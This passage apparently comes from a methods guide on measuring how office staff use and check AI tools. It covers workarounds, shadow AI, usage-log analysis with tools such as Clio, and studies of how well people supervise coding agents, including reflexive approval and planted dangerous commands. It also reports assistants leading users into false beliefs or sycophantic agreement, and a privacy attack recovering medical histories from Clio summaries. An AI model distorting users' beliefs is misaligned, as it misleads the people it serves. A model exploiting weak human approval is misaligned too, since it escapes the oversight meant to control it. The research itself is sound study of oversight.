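The chatbot's answer to that last request may have prompted the new paragraph, even though comparing the answer with the paper would reveal no copied text. The observer should mark which entries come from watching and which from the analyst's explanation. Someone should fill in later, in a separate column, whether the output was right, because an observer who already knows that a figure is wrong will tend to remember the checking as careless.

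Workarounds need their own code. Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, asked 15 people to enter records into three simple forms, where 45 of each person's 78 records didn't fit. The participants didn't know the study was about workarounds. They gave up on only 22 of the 675 records that didn't fit. For the rest, they changed the data to suit the form, used part of the form for something else, explained the problem in a comment box, or dropped some of the data. One researcher labelled the records and another reviewed the labels, a precaution that takes little effort in an office study too.

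The forms contained no AI and the task was scripted, but the categories also apply to AI use. When the analyst retypes spreadsheet rows as text, she changes the data to suit the tool. If she typed in only the first ten rows, she would lose the rest. Losing data is more dangerous, because the chatbot may describe a trend in ten rows as fluently as one in forty. Zaheri and colleagues found more than one kind of workaround in 245 records, so an observer should be able to assign several codes to a single use.

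### Opening a result and using it

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, before the chatbot era, they watched the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months and took detailed notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. They held 12 formal interviews and 21 informal ones, which took place during the work or in short breaks and were often about a recent case. They also collected medical notes, drawings and the AI makers' technical documents, and watched some cases during an AI outage.

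The three departments used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans and breast cancer on mammograms, and to estimate the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. In each department, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the AI's result. All of the radiologists appeared to be using the tools, so a count of how often they opened the results would have made the departments look alike.

The lung tool's results differed from the radiologists' own readings in most of the cases observed. When that happened, the radiologists zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. One found three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The breast radiologists, who saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each, usually glanced at a disputed mark and dismissed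 it. "I blow so many things off," one said. The bone-age radiologists went back to the same X-ray and the same textbook pictures, found nothing new in them, and rarely changed their minds.

Attitudes didn't explain the difference, since radiologists in all three departments were positive about adopting AI. Nor did the tools' explanations, since none of the tools gave reasons for its results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how much time radiologists had, whether the tool seemed to detect things they missed, and how much they could investigate in the images. A hospital could have recorded that a doctor had reviewed every AI result, but in two of the departments that record would have been very weak evidence of human oversight.

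The researchers couldn't say whether ignoring the breast tool was under-reliance or good sense, because they had no long-term record of what happened to the patients. The results also don't transfer directly to the food distributor, whose analyst asks the chatbot before she has an opinion of her own. The hospital's tools didn't change during the study, because American regulators require new approval for changes, but an office chatbot may change between the first week of fieldwork and the second. The notes should therefore include the model's name and the date.

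### Who does the checking

Over eight months in 2025, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan studied a US technology company of about 200 people that paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. They observed employees on site two days a week, tracked internal messages, and conducted more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. They describe the study in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), written for Harvard Business Review and reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership.

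Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers began taking on engineering tasks. Under the definitions used here, this could be repurposing even if the tool was a coding assistant doing what its maker advertised, because intended use includes the intended users. Usage logs also show people using coding agents mostly for tasks other than writing code.

As a result, the engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting colleagues' AI-assisted code, coaching the people who had produced it, and finishing incomplete work. Much of that help happened in chat threads or at people's desks, outside formal code review. An observer who sat only with the designers might have concluded that they got working software with almost no effort. In the cost calculation for checking, *c* has to include the engineers' time as well as the designers'.

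Ranganathan and Ye also found people sending prompts at lunch, during meetings and just before leaving their desks, and work spilling into evenings and early mornings. An observer who leaves at five will miss some of this, which is a good reason to add diaries. The research covers one company and was still in progress when they described it. The article is good evidence that checking can move from the person using the AI to a colleague, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because it doesn't report how many designers wrote code or how much of that code was faulty.

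### How a workaround comes about

Observers who see a workaround need to know what led to it. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on about 300 articles to describe how workarounds arise. Alter holds that a workaround must serve a goal, so mistakes and accidents don't count. For example, an analyst who pastes in a figure without opening its source hasn't worked around the rule that requires it if she has never heard of that rule. The observer can only tell whether she knew the rule by asking her.

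*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each step of the theory with Lee's own project at a university. It is an autoethnography based on Lee's field notes and on emails from the time.

1. **Intentions, goals and interests.** Managers, designers and workers all want something from a system, and their wishes may conflict. At the university, the project was meant to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund.
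2. **Structure.** The way of working has its own design, rules, targets, monitoring and rewards. The fund's transaction log was heading for more than 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, and a senior leader insisted on central approval and a budget of nothing.
3. **Perceived need.** Somebody meets an obstacle and thinks it has to be overcome. Tests showed that the log wouldn't fit in Copilot's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.
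4. **Possible workarounds.** People think of ways round the obstacle and weigh up the effort, the benefit and the risk, including the risk of getting caught. What they can think of depends on what they know. Lee went from "The AI cannot do this" to asking whether the data could be prepared for the AI in advance.
5. **Selection.** They choose one of the options or drop the idea. Their own attitudes matter here, and so does what they expect colleagues to think. Lee chose to write a program.
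6. **Development and execution.** This can take minutes or months. Lee's script, in the programming language Python, joined and summarised the raw records into short report files that a custom version of Copilot could read.
7. **Consequences.** Some are local and others reach further. The tool now worked, but it relied on an unofficial script that Lee had developed in private, outside the university's normal oversight.

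An observer watching the screen would have seen the sixth step and perhaps the third. Lee and colleagues say the harder work was office politics. A manager publicly questioned Lee's job title, and progress stopped for months until a senior academic stepped in. An outside observer might never have heard about this, though the account gives only Lee's side. It also focuses more on getting the tool to work than on whether its answers were right, and it gives no error rate. If the script summarised something badly, the staff asking Copilot about the fund would have had no easy way to notice.

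They would also have struggled to replace the script if Lee left. The project was meant to let non-technical staff work without technical help, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the workaround reinforced their dependence on it. An observer looking for dependence on AI should therefore ask who keeps the tool running.

Alter's sequence is neater than what happens in practice. He calls it a basically rationalist view and notes that people can improvise within seconds. Lee and colleagues fitted their account to the steps afterwards, using a version of the model from *Understanding theory of workarounds in practice* (2019), so the good fit doesn't test the theory. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk also found, in *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (2019), that studies in the research behind the theory had used "workaround" for different things, which casts doubt on some of the theoretical conclusions. For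 fieldwork, the steps are most useful as a list of things to ask about.

### Breaking a rule or finishing the tool

Many researchers have treated workarounds as a kind of disobedience. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) notes that the literature mostly links them with worse performance, and an article on health technology that Alter quotes calls them "inherently dangerous". Lee and colleagues argue instead that models like the one behind Copilot come unfinished and have to be fitted to each real job, so the person who does this is completing the system. On this view, the script was part of putting Copilot into use, and managers should treat such workarounds as information about what the official tool lacks.

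That argument is persuasive for the script, because the limit Lee worked around protected nobody. But a general-purpose model is unfinished for every job, so someone could also use the argument to excuse the recruiter who screens CVs with Copilot in breach of its maker's terms.

It helps to ask what the obstacle was for. Alter quotes a study of five nursing homes whose ordering system blocked excessive doses of medicine. Staff bypassed this safety check by entering several smaller doses that added up to the full amount, when they could have discussed the order with the pharmacist or doctor. He also describes engineering analysts who entered pipes carrying hot fluid as though they ran cold, because they knew from experience that the software gave wrong answers otherwise. An observer with no knowledge of piping would have recorded this as entering false data.

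The analyst's forty retyped rows could be either kind of case. If the company blocked spreadsheets to keep sales figures away from the chatbot's maker, she has completely defeated the block. If it just bought a cheap licence that doesn't accept files, she has wasted twenty minutes and perhaps mistyped a number. The observer can't tell which by watching her, so they have to ask whoever set up the block. They also have to find out whether she knew the reason for it, because Alter argues that workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when the people devising them don't understand the routine they are avoiding.

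Some workarounds deserve to become official. In Eclipse, a programming tool, people typed -1 to mean "no upper limit" in a box that took only whole numbers, and Zaheri and colleagues report that this is now a documented feature. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* finds that workarounds can become official practice, or lead to a redesign that removes the original problem, when colleagues see or hear about them and the organisation has a way of adopting them. The danger is that a temporary fix becomes permanent. In one factory that Alter describes, engineers set up a temporary manual fix while they installed a new grinding machine. The operators grew used to it and wouldn't let the engineers remove it, so the factory never got the full benefit of the machine.

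### Tools the employer didn't approve

Shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work without their organisation's approval or knowledge. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) looked for it in organisations that ought to be strict about unapproved tools. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they held video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 32 senior people from 27 Australian providers of energy, water and sewerage, or communications.

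Interviewees in 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. Staff used public chatbots to draft reports and emails, make sense of regulations, summarise spreadsheets and get help with code. The reasons given were that the tools save time, everybody has one on their phone, and the approved version arrived late or did less. Staff often kept using public tools after an approved one became available. Several organisations reported that staff had put sensitive material, including engineering drawings and regulatory submissions, into public tools, though interviewees generally described the harm as limited and the intentions as good.

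Repurposing can happen without shadow AI. One interviewee described staff using approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, in ways nobody had assessed. Others said software suppliers were switching on new AI features in products the organisation already had. An observer who checks only for banned websites will miss both the repurposing and the new features.

These are managers' reports about other people's behaviour, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may miss what happens on the front line. One manager's estimate that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used shadow AI shouldn't be quoted as a measurement. Reports that there was no unapproved use are weaker evidence still. Interviewees reported no unapproved use of agents, but one of them also said that staff had built their own systems for querying documents and that managers found out only when the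 builders wanted to share them. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked public tools early. The block may have worked, but interviewees elsewhere warned that bans lead staff to use AI on personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all".

### What people hide and what they don't know

People also hide their use of permitted tools. A 2026 study of how people learn to use generative AI at work is titled *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, and anyone who shares that view will try to hide their use from an observer too. Lee built the script in private, and Lee and colleagues argue that office politics helped keep it unofficial. The best protection is the employer's written promise that nothing in the notes will lead to discipline. The promise needs an exception for serious harm, such as pasting customers' records into a public chatbot, and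 staff should hear about the exception before they agree to take part.

People also behave differently when someone is watching, as Bainbridge's night-shift operators did. An observer can reduce the effect by staying long enough for people to get used to being watched, and by ignoring the first day or two. Comparing observed work with unobserved work is better still. In the study by Long and colleagues, a researcher sat in on four of each participant's ten sessions and the tool logged all ten, which makes it possible to check whether people edit more when observed. At the food distributor, the observer could ask for the analyst's drafts and chat history from a week when nobody was sitting beside her.

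Honest people can be wrong about themselves, which is a harder problem. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business that she was most surprised by a contrast in how people talked. While prompting and experimenting, they described momentum and a sense of being able to do more, but when they stepped back, some said they felt busier and more stretched. An interviewer who spoke to them at only one of those times would have missed the other account. People can also feel confident about AI output while missing its defects. The analyst's explanation of why she trusted a figure shows what she believes about her checking, so the observer still has to look at what she opened.

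Surveys rely entirely on this kind of self-knowledge. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) examines how scientific and administrative staff perceive Microsoft 365 Copilot, including how useful they find it for different everyday tasks. An employer can learn from their answers where people see value in the tool, whether the two groups differ, and which tasks to observe first, but not whether the output was right or whether anyone checked it. Someone may find Copilot very useful for summaries because it spares her from reading the originals, and a survey would count that as a success.

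An anonymous survey can also reveal unapproved tools that staff would never mention to an observer. The resulting percentage may still be too low or too high, since some people will hide their use and others will exaggerate it if their managers are keen on AI. It also matters who paid for the survey, because a company that sells software for detecting unapproved AI benefits from a high figure, and one that sells chatbots benefits if users say they are satisfied.

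Vague survey wording can obscure more than respondents deliberately conceal. Suppose that the food distributor's analyst and the purchasing clerk from the machine-parts firm both tick "I always check AI output", but the analyst means that she rereads it and the clerk means that she opens the contract. With the detection rates assumed earlier, rereading finds one error in twenty and opening the contract finds one in two, so their identical answers hide a tenfold difference in the share of errors found. It would be better to ask which document, if any, the person opened to check the last AI answer they used at work.

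## Reading usage logs

A usage log automatically records what users typed, what the AI system returned and, for some tools, what happened next. Unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The food distributor's log would show that its analyst asked for the size of the cold-storage market, got "£3.4 billion" and typed nothing more. It would also hold every other chat on the company's account that year, including those from weeks when no observer was present. Logs are therefore good for counting, which fieldwork does badly, but much worse for finding out whether anyone checked the answer.

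### From chats to percentages

A company's log might hold 20,000 chats, which is too many to read, and its staff would probably not want them all read. Researchers with the same problem draw a random sample, remove names and other private details, and have a language model label each conversation using a rubric, a written set of definitions. They compare some of those labels with labels given by people, group similar conversations into clusters, and report how common each label or cluster is.

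A random sample of chats gives more weight to people who use the tool more. If one analyst wrote 2,000 of the 20,000 chats, about a tenth of the sample will be hers, and her habits could be mistaken for the company's. An employer that wants to know how many people do something should sample people first and then take a few chats from each.

The rubric needs an option for "nothing notable" or "can't tell". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an invented example of what happens without one. A model asked to record each user's attitude to running might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because people sit down to read. Likewise, a model asked "What did this user fail to check?" would find a failure in every chat at the food distributor.

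Comparing the labels with human ones is only useful if people can agree on the labels themselves. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, a collection of programmers' sessions with AI agents, had two people independently label 90 prompts by what the programmer wanted. They agreed on 68, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

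kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement was about 16%, so kappa is (0.756 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or 0.71. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two people then settled their differences, and the best model matched 76 of 100 agreed labels, about as often as the people had matched each other.

Where a tool records actions automatically, researchers can also check labels against those records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code and used a model to label sessions by the kind of work. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, the records showed that lines of code had changed.

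Even a fairly accurate labelling model can badly overstate something uncommon. Say the food distributor samples 2,000 chats, and the model flags 180 of them, or 9%, as requests for market data. A hand check suggests that it catches 90% of real requests but also flags 5% of the other chats. If *p* is the true share of requests, then

0.09 = 0.9 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*),

so *p* is about 4.7%. That is roughly 94 chats, of which the model caught 85. The other 95 flags are mistakes. The company can correct its percentage this way, but it can't tell which flags are the wrong ones without reading the chats, so it would be reckless to confront anyone on the strength of a flag.

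### How Clio works without people reading the chats

Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study conversations with its Claude models. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe it in *Clio* (2024), a model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard method called k-means groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. A model then writes a title and short description for each cluster and arranges the clusters under broader headings. A human analyst sees only those headings, descriptions and counts.

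Clio protects privacy in four layers. The first model has instructions to leave private details out of its answers, so the analyst's chat might become "user asks for the size of a national market for a business report". Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private details, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains any.

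To test Clio's sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so price is unlikely to stop an employer from building something similar.

The 94% figure applies to topics, however, which don't include over-reliance. Anthropic's 2026 appendix says the original tests didn't cover questions about how a model behaved or what a user felt. It also says Clio's descriptions sometimes give the worst interpretation of a conversation, partly because the instructions encourage the model to name harms clearly. For example, Clio can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure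 how common something is and clusters to understand what each category contains.

Badly worded questions are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats to see what caused a strange result. Anthropic (2026) had this problem when it let three outside groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public set of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one question's results because it suspected that the question was badly worded.

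One of the three studies, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), from a Stanford group, examined how much of the work people keep for themselves. Of the conversations in which the stakes could be judged, 56% involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People led the collaboration in 72% of conversations. That is mildly reassuring, but people can lead without checking the output. The food distributor's analyst decided what her paper needed, asked for it and chose where to put it, so her chat could easily count as human-led.

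### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to search a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that might leave people less in control of their own lives. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

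In reality distortion, the assistant leads the person to believe something false, for instance that the forest is degraded scrubland. In value judgement distortion, the person knows the facts but adopts the assistant's view of what matters, perhaps that economic needs should come first. In action distortion, the person sees the forest accurately and wants to protect it but, short of time, has the assistant write their public comment, which fails to express their position.

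A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation created an opening for distortion. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. That creates potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation contained some sign of it, such as an action based on a false belief, or regret ("It wasn't me") over a message the assistant had written.

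A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, keeping almost 90% of the relevant ones. A larger model then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for the other two kinds were lower, but above one in 10,000. Actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion, but they point out that people may never notice it, or may notice and not return to tell the chatbot.

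Rates this low are very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the figure for severe reality distortion. The check against human labels can't rule this out. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale that counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The paper's narrow margins of error cover only sampling error. Sharma and colleagues say that their method doesn't give high-precision estimates, and the severe rates support little more than the conclusion that such cases are "rare, but not absent".

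They also used the model to look for signs that people needed the assistant to function. Thousands of conversations showed moderate or severe signs, including some in which users asked whether to shower or eat first. These people had told the chatbot that they depended on it. An analyst who can no longer structure a board paper alone has no reason to tell the chatbot, and may not know it herself, so a low rate of such signs would be weak evidence that few people in an office are dependent.

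A separate sample covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those where users had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only for actual distortions of judgement or action, where the signs often included regret. People who rate their chats aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, an employer that uses satisfaction scores to find bad reliance may miss some of the worst chats because they score well.

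The rates don't apply to an office. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately exclude some problems that matter at work. They don't count lost skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their rubric classes fabricated information as severe, but a labelling model would have to detect that the £3.4 billion figure was invented before it could flag the analyst's chat.

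### Approving less and interrupting more

Unlike most chat logs, agent logs record how people supervise the work. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work after a user's message), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

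The rise in automatic approval could mean that people get careless as they become familiar with the tool, much as Bainbridge's operators struggled to keep watching a plant that rarely went wrong. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users supervise differently. They stop approving every step, let the agent run, and interrupt when something needs correcting. Someone who approves each action can object before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt.

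The interruptions only partly support Anthropic's reading, because not all of them are clearly supervision. A model sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is clearly supervision. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely users supervise the agent.

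The two averages also don't show that the same sessions had both automatic approval and more interruptions. Suppose experienced users approve everything automatically in 40% of their sessions and never watch or interrupt those, but interrupt in 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 15% = 9%, which matches the published figure. An employer with its own logs could settle this by calculating the interruption rate separately for automatically approved sessions, and could then check whether the interruptions came before or after the agent's mistakes took effect.

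The groups also differ in how heavily they used the tool. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Intervening less can also be sensible when the tool has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

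Anyone repeating the study now would also have to account for a change in the product. In August 2026, Anthropic made a mode with less manual review the default on several plans, partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A jump in automatic approval after that date may only mean that people didn't change their settings.

### How much of the agent's code people keep

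Unlike most logs, SWE-chat links each session with a coding agent to the programmer's commits, which are saved changes to a project. Its second version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The programmers had installed a tool that records the sessions and links them to the commits. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit an agent made, marked who wrote each line, and compared the result with the commit.

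They sorted the sessions by the share of committed code the agent had written, and they call sessions "vibe coding" when that share was at least 99%.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's code that survived into the commit | Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25.0% | not applicable | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
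| Agent, almost entirely | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Across the sessions where agents contributed code, 59.4% of what they produced survived, compared with 65.0% in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything. Programmers may keep more in those sessions because they hand over the whole job when the agent is likely to do it well, so more of the code is right, or because they check it less. Baumann and colleagues say that they can't tell which. A company that tracked only how much AI output its staff kept could not tell a careless team from a team with an excellent tool.

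The group definitions probably also explain part of the gap. If a programmer rewrites much of the agent's code, the programmer's share of the commit rises above 1% and the session falls in the middle row. The bottom row therefore leaves out some of the sessions in which people changed the most.

Other measures from the same logs give mixed evidence on this question. Programmers corrected, rejected or reported problems with the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent was writing everything. This suggests they were paying attention, although the model that labelled these reactions got only 79% right in a test of whether a prompt was pushback at all. But an automatic scanner found over three times as many new security flaws per line where the agent wrote nearly everything. Programmers may have missed these flaws through lack of care, though a person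 can read code closely and still miss a security flaw, and the types of project may differ between the groups.

Unintended uses are easier to find in these logs than careless ones. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, while only 12.1% asked for new code. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions counted whole sessions instead of prompts, and found that 56% were mainly for writing, fixing or testing code or for coordinating other agents. Both results can be true because a programmer building one feature may first ask several questions about the old code. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent on writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20% between October 2025 and April 2026. An employer that bought a coding agent only for its engineers would want to know whether the same was happening at its own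 company.

SWE-chat also shows why comparing one year's figure with the next can mislead. In the first version, from April 2026, only 44.3% of the agents' code survived. By September the figure was 59.4%, but the number of projects had more than tripled and the mix of agents had changed. Better agents, different programmers and less scrutiny could each account for some of the rise.

Some failures never enter the data. If a programmer discards everything the agent did, there is no commit and no log. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could affect their success ratings, which a model gave each session on a scale of 0 to 100. The recorded sessions average 73.2. If 10% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. An employer can do the same calculation for any figure that leaves out abandoned work.

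### What happens outside the log

If one analyst pastes the AI's £3.4 billion figure straight into her paper and another first checks it against the trade survey, their logs are identical because the check happened after the chat ended.

None of the large studies has a full record of whether people checked the AI's output. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used or discarded the code from its 400,000 sessions. It also notes that an agent that seems to run unsupervised may have a person reviewing its work later, in a customer's own system. Follow-up questions are a poor substitute for a record of checking, because a user can type "are you sure?" without having opened a single source.

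The company log also leaves out work done in other tools, so someone reading it could wrongly conclude that the analyst is careless or that the company has no shadow AI. Recording keystrokes and screens would capture some of that work but intrude much more on employees' privacy.

The data also leaves people out. SWE-chat covers only programmers who chose to record their sessions in public, and about 16% of its sessions come from the project of the company that makes the recording tool. Clio's 2024 results, the disempowerment study and the outside researchers' pilot all excluded business accounts. Much of the best-known evidence on how people use Claude therefore comes from personal accounts. Some of those people were certainly working, but without an office's rules, colleagues and approved tools.

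Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and that it isn't suited to finding rare events. It only reports patterns across many conversations, so a single disastrous board paper wouldn't form a cluster.

The easiest way to fill these gaps is to ask the users. The food distributor could pick 50 recent chats at random and, if the users agree, ask each of them within a day or two how they checked and used the answer. Anthropic uses a related method when it combines people's answers in research interviews with summaries of how they use Claude. Interviews also reveal things that logs don't record. When Anthropic studied its own staff, for example, some worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

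### Consent and surveillance

Although the programmers in SWE-chat had installed the recording tool themselves and published their logs, the researchers still removed names, email addresses and passwords before releasing the data. Anthropic instead tells consumer users of Claude that this kind of analysis gives its employees no access to raw conversations and covers only broad patterns. For the Claude Code part of the outside researchers' pilot, Anthropic used data from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, which isn't quite the same as agreeing to take part in a study.

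Those promises cover research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. There are good reasons for that, and Tamkin and colleagues say the company doesn't automatically punish anyone based on a cluster. But it means that a change of settings can turn a tool for learning how people use AI into one for finding out who does what, and an employer could make the same change in an afternoon.

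Researchers disagree about how well the privacy layers work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of Clio on their own machines with artificial medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the chats they targeted. Anthropic gave the summaries from its pilot to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and couldn't. The company thinks an attacker could interfere with its samples, but that doing so would be far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. The results can both be true, because the audit examined one set of published summaries, while the experiment explored what a more determined attacker might do. Neither result justifies telling staff that the analysis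 is perfectly anonymous.

Anonymity is harder still in a small workplace. Clio treats information as private if it could identify a 15-person business, and the food distributor may have only 12 analysts. Leaving out small numbers doesn't always help. If a report sorts 100 chats into three categories and puts 70 in one and 29 in another, anyone can work out that the third contains one chat, and colleagues may well guess whose it is. For a team this small, it is more honest to ask for volunteers and tell them that others might recognise them.

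Consent also means less at work, because an analyst whose manager asks to study her chats may not feel able to refuse, while someone who dislikes a chatbot company's terms can close her account. The employer should at least tell staff before the recording period starts, so that it doesn't search chats they wrote without knowing they would be studied. As with fieldwork, it should tell them who will see the records. It should also tell them what question the study is meant to answer and when it will delete the chats. Someone outside the analysts' line of management should run the study. The law on monitoring staff differs between countries, so the employer needs legal advice before it opens the logs.

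Like an observer's visit, the announcement may lead analysts to move some of their AI use to their phones. A fall in requests for market data the following month therefore wouldn't prove that they had started using the trade survey.

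## Measuring how closely people check AI output

Most AI tools record how often people accept their output, so an acceptance rate is usually the first figure an employer gets. Employers can learn very little about checking from that rate alone. Suppose a programmer has to approve or reject 1,000 commands from a coding agent, and 30 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 30, for an acceptance rate of 97%. A programmer who rejects 30 commands at random without reading any has the same rate, but approves about 29 of the dangerous ones.

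The reason is that a rejection rate mixes two kinds of rejection. Let *p* again be the share of output that is wrong, *h* the share of wrong output that a person rejects, and *f* the share of good output that they reject by mistake. Then

rejection rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The perfect reviewer has an *h* of 1 and an *f* of 0, while the random one has 0.03 for both. Both reject 3%, so you can't tell from that figure how well either of them checks.

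Unless somebody knows how often the tool is wrong, an acceptance rate is as ambiguous as the share of agent-written code that programmers keep in SWE-chat. If the error rate *p* is known, then *h*, the share of wrong outputs that people catch, can't be higher than the rejection rate divided by *p*, because the rejection rate also includes any correct outputs that people reject by mistake. For example, if 10% of commands were dangerous and a programmer rejected 3% of all commands, the programmer caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

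### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This is weak evidence that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most are probably for safe, routine commands, as the company accepts. Anthropic still thinks a rate that high suggests many users click through by reflex. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

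That comparison shows that people don't approve everything, but not that they read plans carefully and commands carelessly, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a competent plan because it isn't what they had in mind, but few people would object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

To measure *h* directly, a researcher has to know which items are wrong, for example by planting errors. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

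With that many testers, sampling error on the overall rate is only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. As in other scripted tasks, the testers had nothing of their own at stake, which could make the result too low, but they knew they were being evaluated, which could make it too high. Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it published the figures to justify relying less on human approval.

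Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse all prompts, then they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent early in a session, but hardly at all after 50 prompts.

The decline fits Bainbridge's point that people can't keep watching for something that rarely happens. But people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the testers who got that far may have been less careful from the start. A study could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing before each session whether the planted command comes early or late, and making sure every tester reaches it.

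### Signals from keys and clicks

Planted errors are hard to use in real work, so researchers have looked for ordinary behaviour that is associated with missing them. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time while a student types. It records whether the student accepts the line with the Tab key, types it out by hand, accepts it and then edits or deletes it, or ignores it. It also records how long the student takes to react and how often they run their program.

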